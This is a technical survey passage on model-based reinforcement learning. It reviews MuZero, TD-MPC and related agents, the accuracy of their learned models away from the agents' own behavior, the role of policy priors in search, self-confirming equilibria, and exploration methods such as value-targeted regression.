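MuZero searches over a list of discrete actions, but a robot's motors can be set to any value in a continuous range. EfficientZero handled this by allowing five settings per motor. That works for a few motors, but a simulated dog with 38 controls would have about 4 × 10²⁶ possible actions at each step.

Hansen, Wang and Su (2022), in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, replaced the tree search with repeated sampling. Their agent, TD-MPC, samples 512 sequences of five actions, predicts the total reward of each and adds an estimated value for the final state. It then samples new sequences near the 64 best, usually for six rounds in all. It executes the first action of the resulting sequence and plans again. A learned policy contributes some of the candidate sequences.

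The loss for one step is

c₁ ( r̂ − r )² + c₂ ( Q(z, a) − [ r + γ Q⁻(z′, π(z′)) ] )² + c₃ ‖ g(z, a) − h⁻(o′) ‖².

The first two terms measure the errors in the reward and in the estimated value Q of taking action a. In the second term, z′ is the next latent state. The third term is a consistency loss like EfficientZero's, where o′ is the next observation. Q⁻ and h⁻ are slowly changing copies of the value network and encoder, used so that the targets don't shift with every update.

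Hansen and colleagues argue that predicting images forces a model to learn irrelevant details such as shading. Their consistency target is an encoding that the reward and value losses also shape, so it doesn't need to contain those details. They tried removing the consistency term and replacing it with image reconstruction or EfficientZero's version, but their own version gave the most consistent results. TD-MPC was the first agent with documented success on the dog tasks.

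Its successor, TD-MPC2, keeps this basic design. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) attributes TD-MPC2's efficient use of data to planning in latent space without a decoder, especially in systems with complex dynamics. Since both agents combine value losses with latent prediction, their success doesn't show that value targets alone are sufficient.

### Chance events

In MuZero, the same latent state and action always lead to the same prediction. That suits chess, but in backgammon the agent has to plan for many possible dice rolls. Stochastic MuZero, which Antonoglou and colleagues introduced in 2022, splits each step in two. The model first predicts the situation after the agent's move, then the probabilities of a set of possible chance outcomes, each leading to a different latent state. The search can therefore branch on chance as well as on actions. To provide an additional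 training signal for these outcomes, an extra encoder assigns each real observation to one of a limited number of codes, and the model learns to predict the probability of each code.

Voelcker and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that Stochastic MuZero changes the model and the search but leaves the bias in the value loss described in the previous section. They tested the effect of that bias by adding noise to the actions of a simulated running humanoid. With little noise, agents trained with either MuZero's loss or the iterative value-aware loss kept their performance. With strong noise, MuZero's loss did no better than the latent prediction loss alone, while the iterative loss kept some of its advantage. The agents used deterministic models, so the experiment did not test Stochastic MuZero itself.

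### Successors that still use only MuZero's targets

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups EfficientZero and Stochastic MuZero with two other MuZero successors, Gumbel MuZero and Sampled MuZero. Gumbel MuZero changes how the search selects actions and computes the policy target, and Sampled MuZero searches over a sample of actions when there are too many to list. Both still train the model on rewards, values and policies alone. EfficientZero, TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 add latent prediction, as did the agents Voelcker and colleagues tested in 2025. The more recent work therefore gives little support for training on value targets alone when data is scarce or the body is hard to control.

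Theorists still study MuZero's original method. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) examines when a latent model learned this way provably works, in systems with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, which take the place of rewards. The model learns its latent dynamics implicitly by predicting future costs, without predicting observations. This setting is much simpler than Atari or a humanoid robot, so researchers can analyze mathematically whether costs alone contain enough information to recover a state that is useful for control.

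## How accurate MuZero's model is away from its own behavior

The theorem about MuZero's loss covers only the behavior policy, but tree search is useful because it also considers actions that this policy would rarely take. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether trained models are accurate enough to evaluate such actions. They trained 30 agents on cartpole, 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft gently) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and saved each agent's networks at several stages of training.

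All three tasks are deterministic and show the agent the full state, which suits MuZero's deterministic model. The agents were trained without auxiliary losses, so the results may not carry over to EfficientZero or TD-MPC, which use them.

### Comparing predicted and real rewards

To measure a model's error for a sequence of h actions, the team took the actions in the true simulator and added up the discounted rewards. They then encoded the starting state, applied the same actions in the learned model and added up the predicted rewards r̂. The value error is the size of the difference:

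| Σₖ γᵏ r_(t+k) − Σₖ γᵏ r̂_(t+k) |, for k from 0 to h − 1.

For a policy, the measure is the absolute value of the average difference over the sequences that the policy would produce. It leaves out the value network's estimate of what happens after the last step, so it tests only the encoder and the dynamics network.

The easiest case is evaluating the behavior policy from states it visits. Errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the longest horizons tested, which were ten steps in cartpole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. The models had been trained over the same numbers of steps. He et al. conclude that the models are not fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected their data.

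This conclusion holds for Bellman updates that start from values of zero, but not necessarily for proper value equivalence. For example, the two-room model in the third section gives correct values although it gets every reward wrong. But MuZero's loss trains the model to predict each reward, so the errors are still failures at what the model was trained to do.

### Judging other policies

The team next tried every possible sequence of eight actions in cartpole and of four in the other two tasks. Cartpole has two actions, which gives 256 sequences from each state. They ranked the sequences by how likely the behavior policy was to choose them and averaged the errors at each rank. Less likely sequences had larger errors in all three tasks and at every stage of training they examined. The pattern seemed to grow stronger as training went on, possibly because the policies became more deterministic.

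Many of the unlikely sequences are ones no sensible policy would choose, and a planner might do well enough without accurate predictions for them. He et al. therefore also used each saved model to evaluate the policies that the same agent followed at other stages of training. Every model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In cartpole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for different policies to earn different rewards.

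The errors about later policies matter most for planning, because those policies are generally better, and a search using an early model can find them only if the model's predictions reflect that. The starting states in this test came from the early agent's own experience, so the model made errors even from familiar states.

### Searching without the policy prior

MuZero's search doesn't treat all actions alike. At each node it follows the action with the largest value of

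Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

As in the first section, Q is the average result of an action so far and N counts tries. P(s, a) is the probability that the prediction network gives to the action. He and colleagues call the network's learned policy the *policy prior*. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of tries. MuZero rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, and untried actions start at 0.

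Suppose a search chooses between two actions, A and B, with prior probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and A's average value stays at 0.6. After 49 tries of A, B's score is only 1.25 × 0.01 × 7 ≈ 0.09, so a search of 50 rounds never tries B. The search would need more than 2,000 rounds to try it. With equal prior probabilities, it would try B on the fourth round.

To test how much this guidance matters, He and colleagues gave every action the same prior probability, which they call free search. They also replaced the value network at the end of each path with random actions inside the model, adding up the predicted rewards for up to 16 steps in cartpole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. For comparison, they ran the same searches in the true simulator.

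Free search with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In cartpole it partly worked after some training, but far less well than free search in the true simulator. Restoring the policy prior helped. With enough rounds, the search then beat the policy prior alone in cartpole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than search in the true simulator did. In Breakout, more rounds improved the search's results, but it never beat the policy prior alone.

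The test is harder for the model than MuZero's normal use. In Lunar Lander, the model had trained on ten-step predictions and now had to predict up to 128 steps, many with random actions. Planning with the true simulator used the same random actions, so the comparison does show that the model's errors limit planning, but not how much they do so in ordinary use, when the value network takes over after a few steps. With the value network in place, full search did substantially better than the policy prior in all three tasks throughout training. He et al. point out that this gain may come from the value network as well as from the model.

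### How the policy prior protects the agent and holds it back

The policy prior learns to imitate the behavior policy, which also supplies the model's data. The model has therefore learned a good deal about most actions with a high prior probability. He and colleagues checked this in cartpole after 2,000 training steps by measuring the model's error on the paths that the search explored. When the search used the policy prior, it stayed closer to the prior's probabilities and the errors were smaller than when it used equal probabilities for all actions. The policy prior partly makes up for MuZero's lack of an explicit estimate of where its model is unreliable.

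The drawback is that the search seldom finds anything far from current behavior. Even if B is the better action, a 50-round search that never tries it produces a policy target of zero for B, and the agent collects little data about it. If the search does reach B, for instance through the random noise MuZero adds during training in board games, the model's prediction is likely to be poor. Planning can still improve the agent by correcting its choices among actions it already takes fairly often.

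With a better model, the search would still need the policy prior to guide it, because the value network is also inaccurate away from MuZero's own behavior. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, replaced the tree search in trained MuZero agents with breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of the policy prior. Performance collapsed even in the true simulator, where the value network was the only learned part that the search still used. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with five actions, five rounds of search try each action once. An agent that then picked the action with the highest estimated value did much worse than one that followed the policy prior.

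Research on learning from recorded data offers a close parallel. In *VPFlow*, Hu and Xu (2026) trained a latent model only to predict how close the agent was to a goal, measured in discounted time steps. Their policy turns a list of random numbers into a short sequence of actions, and training keeps these sequences similar to the recorded ones. Across 30 datasets, the policy alone reached its goals 28.0 percent of the time. A standard search over all actions reduced this to 10.0 percent, while a search over the random numbers, which considers only action sequences the policy could produce, raised it to 52.1 percent.

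Planning with the same kind of model was thus harmful or very useful depending on where it searched. Hu and Xu also found that the model planned well even though its predicted latent states were far from the encoded ones. Training it to match the encoded states instead reduced this error by one to eight orders of magnitude but did not improve success on any of the four datasets they examined. On one, success fell from 79.2 percent to zero because nothing in this setup kept the encoder from giving nearly constant outputs.

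Relying on a policy prior can also bias the value estimates. According to *DPMPC* (2026), agents such as TD-MPC learn the value of following the prior, but the planner chooses their actions. When the prior and the planner differ, the value estimate at the end of each planned path is for the wrong policy. *DPMPC* uses a more flexible prior and trains it to stay close to the planner's choices.

### How much planning adds

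Hamrick and colleagues measured what search contributes at each stage of MuZero's operation. Their eight tasks were Ms. Pacman, a smaller version of it called Minipacman, the Atari game Hero, Sokoban, Go on a 9-by-9 board and three simulated control tasks. Search can supply policy targets, choose the actions that generate training data, and choose actions in the final test. The team turned these uses on and off, and scored the agents on a scale from 0 for an untrained policy to 100 for full MuZero:

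| Use of full tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None; targets from one step of lookahead | 46.7 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Computing policy targets | 68.5 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both, and choosing actions in the test | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. In a second experiment, switching off search for fully trained agents only during the test lowered their results by 7.4 percentage points. Searching for 625 rounds, much longer than in training, gave a median result 4.7 points below that of the usual search, possibly because errors in the model accumulated.

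Replacing the learned model with the true simulator typically added only about two points. The score more than doubled in Ms. Pacman, but there the simulator also provided information that the screen doesn't show, such as when the ghosts would become dangerous again. Deep search made little difference to training in most tasks, and looking two steps ahead gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go.

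Search during the final test was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-part pendulum. Schrittwieser and colleagues found a similar contrast between Go and Atari. In Go, searches of up to ten seconds per move worked as well with their learned model as with a perfect simulator, although the model had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. In Atari, scores improved slightly with up to about 100 rounds of search and then leveled off, and the policy network already played well without any real search.

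The agents that He and colleagues trained gained more from search than most of those in Hamrick's study. He and colleagues suggest that the policies in the earlier study may already have been close to optimal, leaving search little to improve. That would also explain why the true simulator added so little. But errors in the value network could have the same effect, and they seem to have done so in unfamiliar Minipacman mazes. Search in the true simulator helped somewhat in those mazes, but performance leveled off well below what an agent could reach by training on them, and very long searches reduced it.

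### Latent states that drift from real ones

The experiments so far measured errors in rewards and scores. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) examined the model's latent states. They trained small MuZero agents on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and compared two latent paths for the same sequence of actions. They produced one path by encoding every real observation, and the other by encoding only the first and applying the dynamics network from there. The paths separated, and the predicted states often lay in an entirely different region of the latent space.

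Drift of this kind need not ruin the predictions. De Vries and colleagues tested this by letting agents see the real state only once every several steps and plan from predicted latent states in between. All versions still solved the task with one observation every ten steps, although they had been trained on only three-step predictions. One version with a consistency loss still solved it with one observation every 200 steps. The researchers ran this test only once, and the agents still followed their own policies between observations, so the test gives little evidence about other behavior. The consistency loss also sped up learning on MountainCar but not on CartPole, where rewards are frequent.

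*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, trained MuZero with a decoder that turns latent states back into boards or screens. In 9-by-9 Go and Gomoku (five-in-a-row), the decoded boards stayed accurate for several steps and then blurred. In Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, small moving objects blurred or vanished sooner. Errors were generally larger for positions from the beginning of training, which the final agent no longer encountered. The decoded boards were also blurred when the search tried impossible moves in Gomoku, such as placing a stone on an occupied point.

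Guei and colleagues suggest that search works despite these errors because it averages many value predictions. In Go, the predictions were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so averages over 15 or more steps were much closer to the network's estimates for the real positions. In Pong, the predictions were consistently off in one direction, and averaging made no difference. The team measured this along moves from actual games, but a search also averages over moves that nobody played, where errors may be larger and less balanced.

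Their tests of playing strength fit this account. Longer searches kept improving play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong, which the agent had already mastered. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of rounds. These models differed slightly from the ones He and colleagues studied, because they were trained with a decoder and, for the Atari games, a consistency loss. The decoder had no consistent effect on how well the agents played.

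Consistency losses do not guarantee an accurate model away from the agent's own behavior. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested TD-MPC2, which has such a loss, along with DreamerV3 and a third model on three simple control tasks. They used random actions to cover a wide range of states, then measured how much of the variation in the encoded latent states each model could predict. In cartpole, TD-MPC2 predicted 97 percent of this variation ten steps ahead when it received the physical state, but only 30 percent when it learned from images. Its controller solved the task in both cases.

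Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then removed TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy networks and planned with its latent dynamics alone. The accurate models did as well as before. The image-based models for cartpole and a pendulum task did much worse, so the other networks had been compensating for poor dynamics. They trace part of the problem to poor estimates of velocity.

### A planning tool or a training signal

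These findings leave two explanations of MuZero's success. One is that the model is useful for planning, because it lets the agent compare moves before making them. The other, which He et al. speculate is the main one, is that learning to predict several steps ahead gives the value and policy networks a better internal representation of the task, even if the model predicts the results of new behavior poorly.

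Hamrick's agents used the model for search throughout training and kept about 90 percent of their score when search was removed in the final test. That result seems to favor the second explanation, but agents trained without full search reached less than half of MuZero's score. The policy had learned the results of earlier planning, so search had less to add in the final test. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) shows the same transfer in a different system. A policy proposed four actions at each step, and a world model and a value estimate picked the best. Training on these choices raised the policy's success rate from 57.1 to 65.3 percent when it acted alone.

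The model is therefore useful for planning during both training and play, and in Go it works very well. In the Atari and control tasks, the evidence suggests that it can help the agent choose among actions that the policy already rates as likely, but that it isn't reliable enough for a search unrestricted by the policy.

The experiments don't test whether the model also improves the networks' internal representations. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's loss with Q-learning, they removed both the multi-step predictions and the search, so the drop in score could have come from losing either one. A direct test would train the same networks to predict rewards and values several steps ahead without using them to search.

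## How a wrong model can keep confirming itself

MuZero's model is most accurate for the policy that collected its data, and the agent arrived at that policy with the model's help. If the model wrongly makes an action look bad, the agent may never take it, and so never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

Game theorists call a stable situation of this kind a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Fudenberg and Levine define it in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993) by two conditions: each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and these beliefs are correct along the path of play. Beliefs about moves that nobody makes can be wrong, and the players could repeat the game forever without finding out. In a Nash equilibrium, beliefs must also be correct off the path.

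*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives an example from economic policy. A government believes that low inflation would cause high unemployment, so it keeps inflation high. Unemployment stays low, as the government expected. It would also have stayed low with low inflation, but the government never finds out.

*A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with a single decision maker, which is closer to reinforcement learning. The decision maker considers only models that predict the same observations as the true model for the action she takes, and that action is the best one according to her beliefs. For a model-based agent, the learned model corresponds to the beliefs and the policy to the action. The agent is stuck if planning with the model returns the current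 policy and the data from that policy fit the model.

### Two routes

Suppose an agent chooses between two routes on every trip. Route A gives a reward of 5 and route B gives 10, but the model predicts 5 for A and 3 for B. The planner picks A, and the agent receives 5, as predicted. After a thousand trips, every prediction the agent has tested was correct, but it has received 5 less per trip than it would have on route B.

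This model is properly value equivalent with respect to the policy "always take A", because the policy is worth 5 in both the model and the environment. It is wrong only about "always take B", whose value it predicts as 3 instead of 10. A loss computed on the agent's own trips can't reveal this error. If the model had predicted 12 for B, the agent would have tried B, received 10 and corrected the estimate. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) suggests that a lack of such corrections is why DreamerV3 agents have trouble when they learn only from another agent's recordings.

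An agent might still try B if it took into account that the result could improve its later choices. Fudenberg and Levine calculated how patient it would have to be. In their model, a player chooses repeatedly between an old option that is worth 0 and a new one that pays either 1 or −1. The player updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and plans ahead, discounting each later round by a factor δ. The last column of the table gives the discounted share of time that she spends on the better option:

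| Expected payoff of new option | True average payoff | δ | Share of time on better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.39 |

In the first row, the player is too impatient to try the new option. In the second, she is patient enough to try it, but a few unlucky results can send her back to the old option for good, which is why the share is only about half. In the third, she is patient but too pessimistic to try it. In the last row, she starts with an overestimate and always discovers the mistake eventually, but she loses a lot of reward before she does.

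A planner that only maximizes reward in its current model gives no weight to gaining information, so it behaves like the impatient player unless random noise in its actions makes it try B.

### Missing data and discarded detail

The error about route B comes from missing data, which would mislead a likelihood-trained model just as easily. Even a model that reproduces its data perfectly can have this problem. In *Memento 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes world models as computer programs, and the system accepts a program only if it reproduces every recorded observation exactly. Several programs can pass this test. For example, if every wall seen so far stands in column 7, the rules "a box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" fit the records equally well, but they give different predictions once a wall appears somewhere else.

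A value-aware loss adds a second way to go wrong, because it can discard details that the agent has seen. The following example adapts one from Battigalli and colleagues. An urn contains 45 black, 35 green and 10 yellow balls. A player who doesn't know these numbers wins 1 euro if she correctly bets on the color of the next ball. She keeps betting on green and wins 39 percent of the time. That is better than the one in three she would expect if the colors were equally common, so she may conclude that green is the best bet, even though black would win half the time.

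In the original example the player learns only whether she has won, so she can't tell how many of the losing balls were black. Suppose instead that she sees every ball. A model trained to predict the balls would learn that half of them are black, even though she never bets on black. Anyone who knows the rules of the bet could then work out that black is better. A model trained only to predict the winnings from her bets has to distinguish green from the other colors, but it can treat black and yellow as the same, which discards the evidence that would have changed her choice.

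| | Missing data | Discarded detail |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The payoff of route B | How often the ball is black |
| Is the information in the stored data? | No | Yes |
| Does it affect likelihood-trained models? | Yes | Usually only if the model is too small |
| What can correct it? | Trying other actions | Also training on the stored observations |

The second column describes what a value-aware loss permits, which may not be what happens in a given network. For example, the encoder that Ye and colleagues trained without a consistency loss still kept enough information to reconstruct the current screen. Adding a consistency loss doesn't guarantee that the encoder keeps a given detail, because the loss's target is an encoding that may itself leave the detail out.

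The two causes can also occur together. If an agent keeps only latent states and deletes the original observations, its stored data will lack whatever the encoder dropped.

### Is narrow accuracy the goal?

The theory of value equivalence requires much more than a model that is right about the agent's own behavior, so this problem is not a criticism of the theory itself. Grimm and colleagues guarantee optimal planning only if the model gives the correct value to every deterministic policy. The two-route problem has two such policies, and requiring the correct value for "always take B" rules out a prediction of 3. This condition is closer to Nash equilibrium, which requires correct beliefs off the path, than to self-confirming equilibrium.

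Practical algorithms enforce much less. The bound for MuZero's loss covers only the behavior policy, and the variant with 128 stored policies covers some of that policy's predecessors. The definition of proper value equivalence allows a designer to choose a single policy. The resulting model is good enough for evaluating that policy, but it becomes risky when a planner uses it to search for a better one.

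The narrowness is therefore a compromise that is hard to avoid. To train a model on the value of "always take B", the agent needs a reasonable estimate of that value, which requires some experience of B. The theory specifies what the finished model should get right, but the agent still has to collect the data to train it.

### What replay can reach

The easiest remedy is to keep training on old data, known as replay. If an earlier policy took route B even once and the agent still has the record, a prediction of 3 will produce an error every time the model trains on it. Replay also protects against forgetting, since a model trained only on recent trips may lose what it learned about B.

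Another way to use such records is to add the values of past policies to the loss, as Grimm and colleagues did with modest success on Atari. This can make the model keep details that mattered to an earlier policy but not to the current one. However, neither method can supply the payoff of a route that no policy has taken.

To get new data, the agent must try new actions, and the simplest way to do that is to act at random now and then. This is enough when there are only two routes to choose between, because the agent learns B's reward from a single trip. It works badly when the better policy requires many unusual actions in a row. Suppose B requires ten unusual turns, and the agent makes each one with probability 0.05. It will complete the route about once in ten trillion trips.

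Small deviations can even produce misleading evidence. Fudenberg and Levine describe two countries that both grant monopolies to foreign investors. If only one country stops, it loses its investors to the other and its welfare falls to zero. If both stop, the investors stay and each country's welfare rises from about 3.3 to 4. Data from one country stopping at a time would make ending the monopolies look harmful. An agent that changes one action at a time could make the same mistake.

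### Exploring where predictions disagree

A more directed approach is to look for actions whose results the agent can't predict. One common method trains several models on the same data from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to agree where data is plentiful and differ elsewhere, so the agent can use their disagreement as an exploration bonus. Suppose five models all predict 5 for route A, but predict 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for route B. The average for B is 3, with a standard deviation of 1.4. An agent that adds two standard deviations to the average gets 5.8 for B and tries it. If all five models happen to predict 3 for B, the bonus is zero and the agent stays on A.

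*Memento 3* has a related option, in which the system keeps several programs that all fit the same history and picks one at random for each round of planning. It then tests every program against the new observations. Zhao and colleagues introduced this because committing to one program may steer the agent away from evidence against that program. But their agent with a single program cleared every level of the 25 public games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. Apparently, an agent has enough chances to discover its mistakes in those games.

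Training several models takes more computation than training one, and models that predict observations may disagree about details that have no effect on reward. In *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021) get a similar signal from one model and one value function. They estimate the value of the same state in several ways: directly, from one predicted step of reward plus the value of the predicted next state, from two predicted steps, and so on. The true model and the true value function would give the same estimate each way, so if the estimates differ, the model or the value function must be wrong.

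Suppose the value function estimates the value of the entrance to route B at 3. The model predicts a reward of 1 for the first step and a next state that the value function estimates at 6. With γ = 0.9, this gives a second estimate for the entrance of 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, more than twice the first. In a small gridworld, Filos and colleagues left one corner out of the training data. The estimates disagreed there, and the disagreement spread to other states when the model predicted further ahead. They also report that using this disagreement as a signal helped agents explore in tasks with image observations.

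The signal is less reliable when the estimates agree. If an agent trains its value function on trips imagined by the model, both can settle on 3 for route B, and the inconsistency is zero even though both are wrong. Filos and colleagues point out that their signal ignores noise that doesn't affect behavior, which is usually an advantage. But this also means that treating black and yellow balls as the same won't by itself make a model show inconsistency.

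*World Action Verifier* (2026) compares a forward model, which predicts the result of an action, with an inverse model, which infers the action from a change in state. At each step, the agent executes the action on which the two models disagree most and uses the result to improve both.

### How little it takes to change the decision

Radji and Maillard (2025), in *How Hard is it to Confuse a World Model?*, argue that such signals work well in practice but have no direct connection to what optimal exploration requires. The theory of exploration starts from how much evidence the agent has against the models that would change its decision. Radji and Maillard search for a *confusing instance*, a model in which some other policy does better than the current best one, but which is hard to distinguish from the learned model by following the current best policy. They measure the distance between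 the two models by the Kullback–Leibler divergence along the best policy's path, and the smallest such distance is the *suboptimality cost*.

In the two-route example, a model that predicts 10 for B makes the same predictions about A as the learned model, so no number of trips along A can distinguish the two models.

Their experiment used a simulated maze and a small neural network trained on 50,000 random transitions. They saved the network at five stages of training, then altered its dynamics until a route blocked by a wall appeared better than the true shortest path. This took 165 rounds of adjustment for the least trained version and 1,506 for the most trained. The altered model let the agent pass through certain walls but was otherwise little changed.

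A well-trained model was thus harder to confuse. However, the number of rounds measures uncertainty only indirectly, because it also depends on how well the search works. Radji and Maillard have not yet developed an exploration method based on this measure.

### Value-targeted regression

There is one value-aware method with a proof that it can't stay stuck. Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*, combine a loss on predicted values with deliberate optimism. The loss for a model p̂ is

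Σᵢ ( E_p̂[ vᵢ(s′) ] − vᵢ(s′ᵢ) )²,

where s′ᵢ is a recorded next state and vᵢ is the value estimate that the agent was using when it recorded the transition. This differs slightly from Farahmand's iterative loss, which applies the latest estimate to all the data. Here each transition keeps its original target, so the model has to remain consistent with a growing collection of value functions.

Before each episode, the agent goes through three steps:

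1. It finds the model with the lowest loss and keeps every other model whose value predictions on the recorded transitions are close enough to it.
2. Among these, it selects the model that promises the highest return.
3. It follows the best policy for that model during the episode and stores the results.

Suppose the remaining models predict anything from 3 to 12 for route B. The agent plans with the highest prediction, 12, so it tries B. It receives 10, discards the models that don't fit this result, and continues to take B. If the highest remaining prediction for B had been 4, the agent would have stayed on A. This would have been reasonable because the method sets its tolerance so that the true model very probably remains in the set, so B would very probably be worth no more than 4.

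The proof relies on the same idea. Let v* be the best possible return, v_k the return that the selected model promises, and v_π the return that its policy really earns. As long as the true model is in the set, v_k is at least v*. The loss from not acting optimally is therefore limited by

v* − v_π ≤ v_k − v_π.

The right-hand side equals the sum of the model's errors in the expected next value along the path the agent actually takes. The agent collects data on that path, so it can reduce those errors. Unlike in the two-route example, accuracy on the agent's own path is enough here because the model can't undervalue the alternatives.

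Ayoub and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the total reward lost compared with an optimal policy. It is simplest when the environment is a weighted mixture of d known models with unknown weights. For episodes of H steps and T steps in all, the regret then grows no faster than

d √(H³ T),

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The average loss per episode shrinks toward zero, and it takes four times as many episodes to halve the bound. The formula doesn't contain the number of states or actions, but d can hide them. If the agent has to learn every transition probability separately, d is the number of actions times the square of the number of states, or 50 for five states and two actions.

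The guarantee has demanding conditions. The agent must know a family of models that contains the true one, and in practice it rarely does. Ayoub and colleagues expect that a larger tolerance could cover this case but leave the details for later work. Finding the most optimistic model in the set is also computationally intractable in general. Finally, the guarantee assumes that the agent gets a fresh start after every episode, so no mistake is permanent, whereas a robot that tries a staircase because its model is optimistic may not get a second try.

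*Prior-dependent analysis of posterior sampling reinforcement learning with function approximation* (2024) uses the same kind of value error to bound the regret of posterior sampling, which plans with a plausible model drawn at random instead of the most optimistic one.

*Mismatched No More* also trains an optimistic model and reports that it can help exploration. But that model is optimistic only about which outcome of an action will occur. In the two-route example, each route has a fixed payoff, so the method would give the agent no extra reason to try B.

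### Value targets without optimism

Ayoub and colleagues tested how much the optimism matters in RiverSwim, a chain of three to five states. The agent starts at the left end, where there is a small reward. The right end has a larger reward, but to reach it the agent has to swim against a current and often makes no progress. The researchers compared value targets to ordinary estimates of the transition probabilities, and they compared optimistic planning to taking occasional random actions.

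Value targets with optimism learned fastest, and the other combinations had barely learned a good policy after 100,000 episodes. With random exploration, value targets did worse than ordinary estimates, even though the team tuned the rate of random actions for each environment. This fits the concern about discarded detail, but an experiment with at most five states can't show how large the effect is in bigger problems.

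Ayoub and colleagues argue that only some environments require careful exploration. This is their reply to the apparent counterexample of MuZero, which plays very well without optimistic exploration. In a board game, self-play also helps to uncover weak moves by giving the agent a changing opponent, which a robot with a safe and familiar route doesn't have.

In their second environment, WideTree, the agent makes two choices, and only the first affects the reward. The optimistic method with value targets quickly found the right first choice, while its model of what followed the second remained poor. The optimistic method with ordinary estimates needlessly kept exploring the second choice. The poor model does no harm as long as the reward function stays the same, but a new goal could make the second choice matter.

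## What happens when the goal or the environment changes

A robot delivers parcels through one of two doors, one red and one blue, and the colors swap sides at random from day to day. The robot gets a reward of 1 for using the left door. As long as its policies ignore color, the color doesn't affect their values, so a value-equivalent model can treat all days as the same. Then the owner moves the reward to the red door, whichever side it is on. The model can only predict an average reward of 0.5 for each door, so the planner has no reason to prefer either, and the robot averages 0.5 per trip when it could get 1.

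Learning the new reward function isn't enough, because the latent state contains no information about color. The robot has to retrain its encoder and its model, which it can do without making new trips if it kept its camera images. A model trained to predict the images would probably already represent the color and would need only the new reward function.

The value-aware losses in the fourth section keep the error Δ_v small for the old value function v. When the reward changes, the value function changes to v′, and training on v does not limit the error Δ_v′. In the gridworld study by Wang and colleagues, the ranking of models with equal total error reversed when a previously irrelevant color began to mark the safe goal.

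### New levels and new tasks

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested how well MuZero copes with new surroundings and new goals. The tests of new surroundings used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game and then played levels they had never seen. The tests of new goals used Meta-World, in which a robot arm has to perform tasks such as pushing or picking up an object.

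They also gave some MuZero agents *self-supervised* targets, which come from the observations themselves. The agents had to reconstruct images, recognize which later frame belongs to a given sequence (a *contrastive* loss), or predict their own future latent states. On new Procgen levels, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest, the averages were:

| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
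| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also learns a value-equivalent model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with image reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with a contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero with latent prediction | 0.64 |

The sixth section left open whether learning a model helps even an agent that doesn't plan with it. The agent in the second row learned to predict five steps ahead but didn't use the predictions for search, and it still gained about two thirds of MuZero's advantage over Q-learning. In these games, much of the benefit therefore came from better internal representations.

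The self-supervised targets helped little when agents trained on only ten levels, but a great deal with 100 or more. In the game Chaser, a decoder could no longer recover the character's exact position from MuZero's latent states after five predicted steps, but it could when MuZero was also trained to reconstruct images. The character's position clearly matters for the score, so MuZero seems to have lost relevant detail. Anand and colleagues suggest that in varied environments, rewards alone may not be enough to learn even the dynamics that the task requires.

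After training on ten Meta-World tasks, MuZero succeeded in 97.6 percent of attempts at those tasks but only 26.5 percent of attempts at new ones. With image reconstruction, it succeeded in 25.0 percent of attempts at new tasks. After training on 45 tasks, it succeeded in 17.7 percent of attempts at new tasks without reconstruction and 18.5 percent with it.

Anand and colleagues offer several explanations. The training data came from behavior suited to the old tasks, and the model may have overemphasized features that mattered for those tasks. The agent also had to discover what the new task rewarded. Even an agent with a perfect simulator would have to do this, so we can learn less about the models from this test.

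Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, directly examined what latent states contain. Vakalis generated images from four slowly changing numbers and added a large irrelevant pattern that dominated the picture. A model similar to DreamerV3 learned to reconstruct the images and predict an additional target. A linear readout of the latent state recovered 10 percent of the variation in the four numbers when the target was a single value, and 76.5 percent when the target covered all four.

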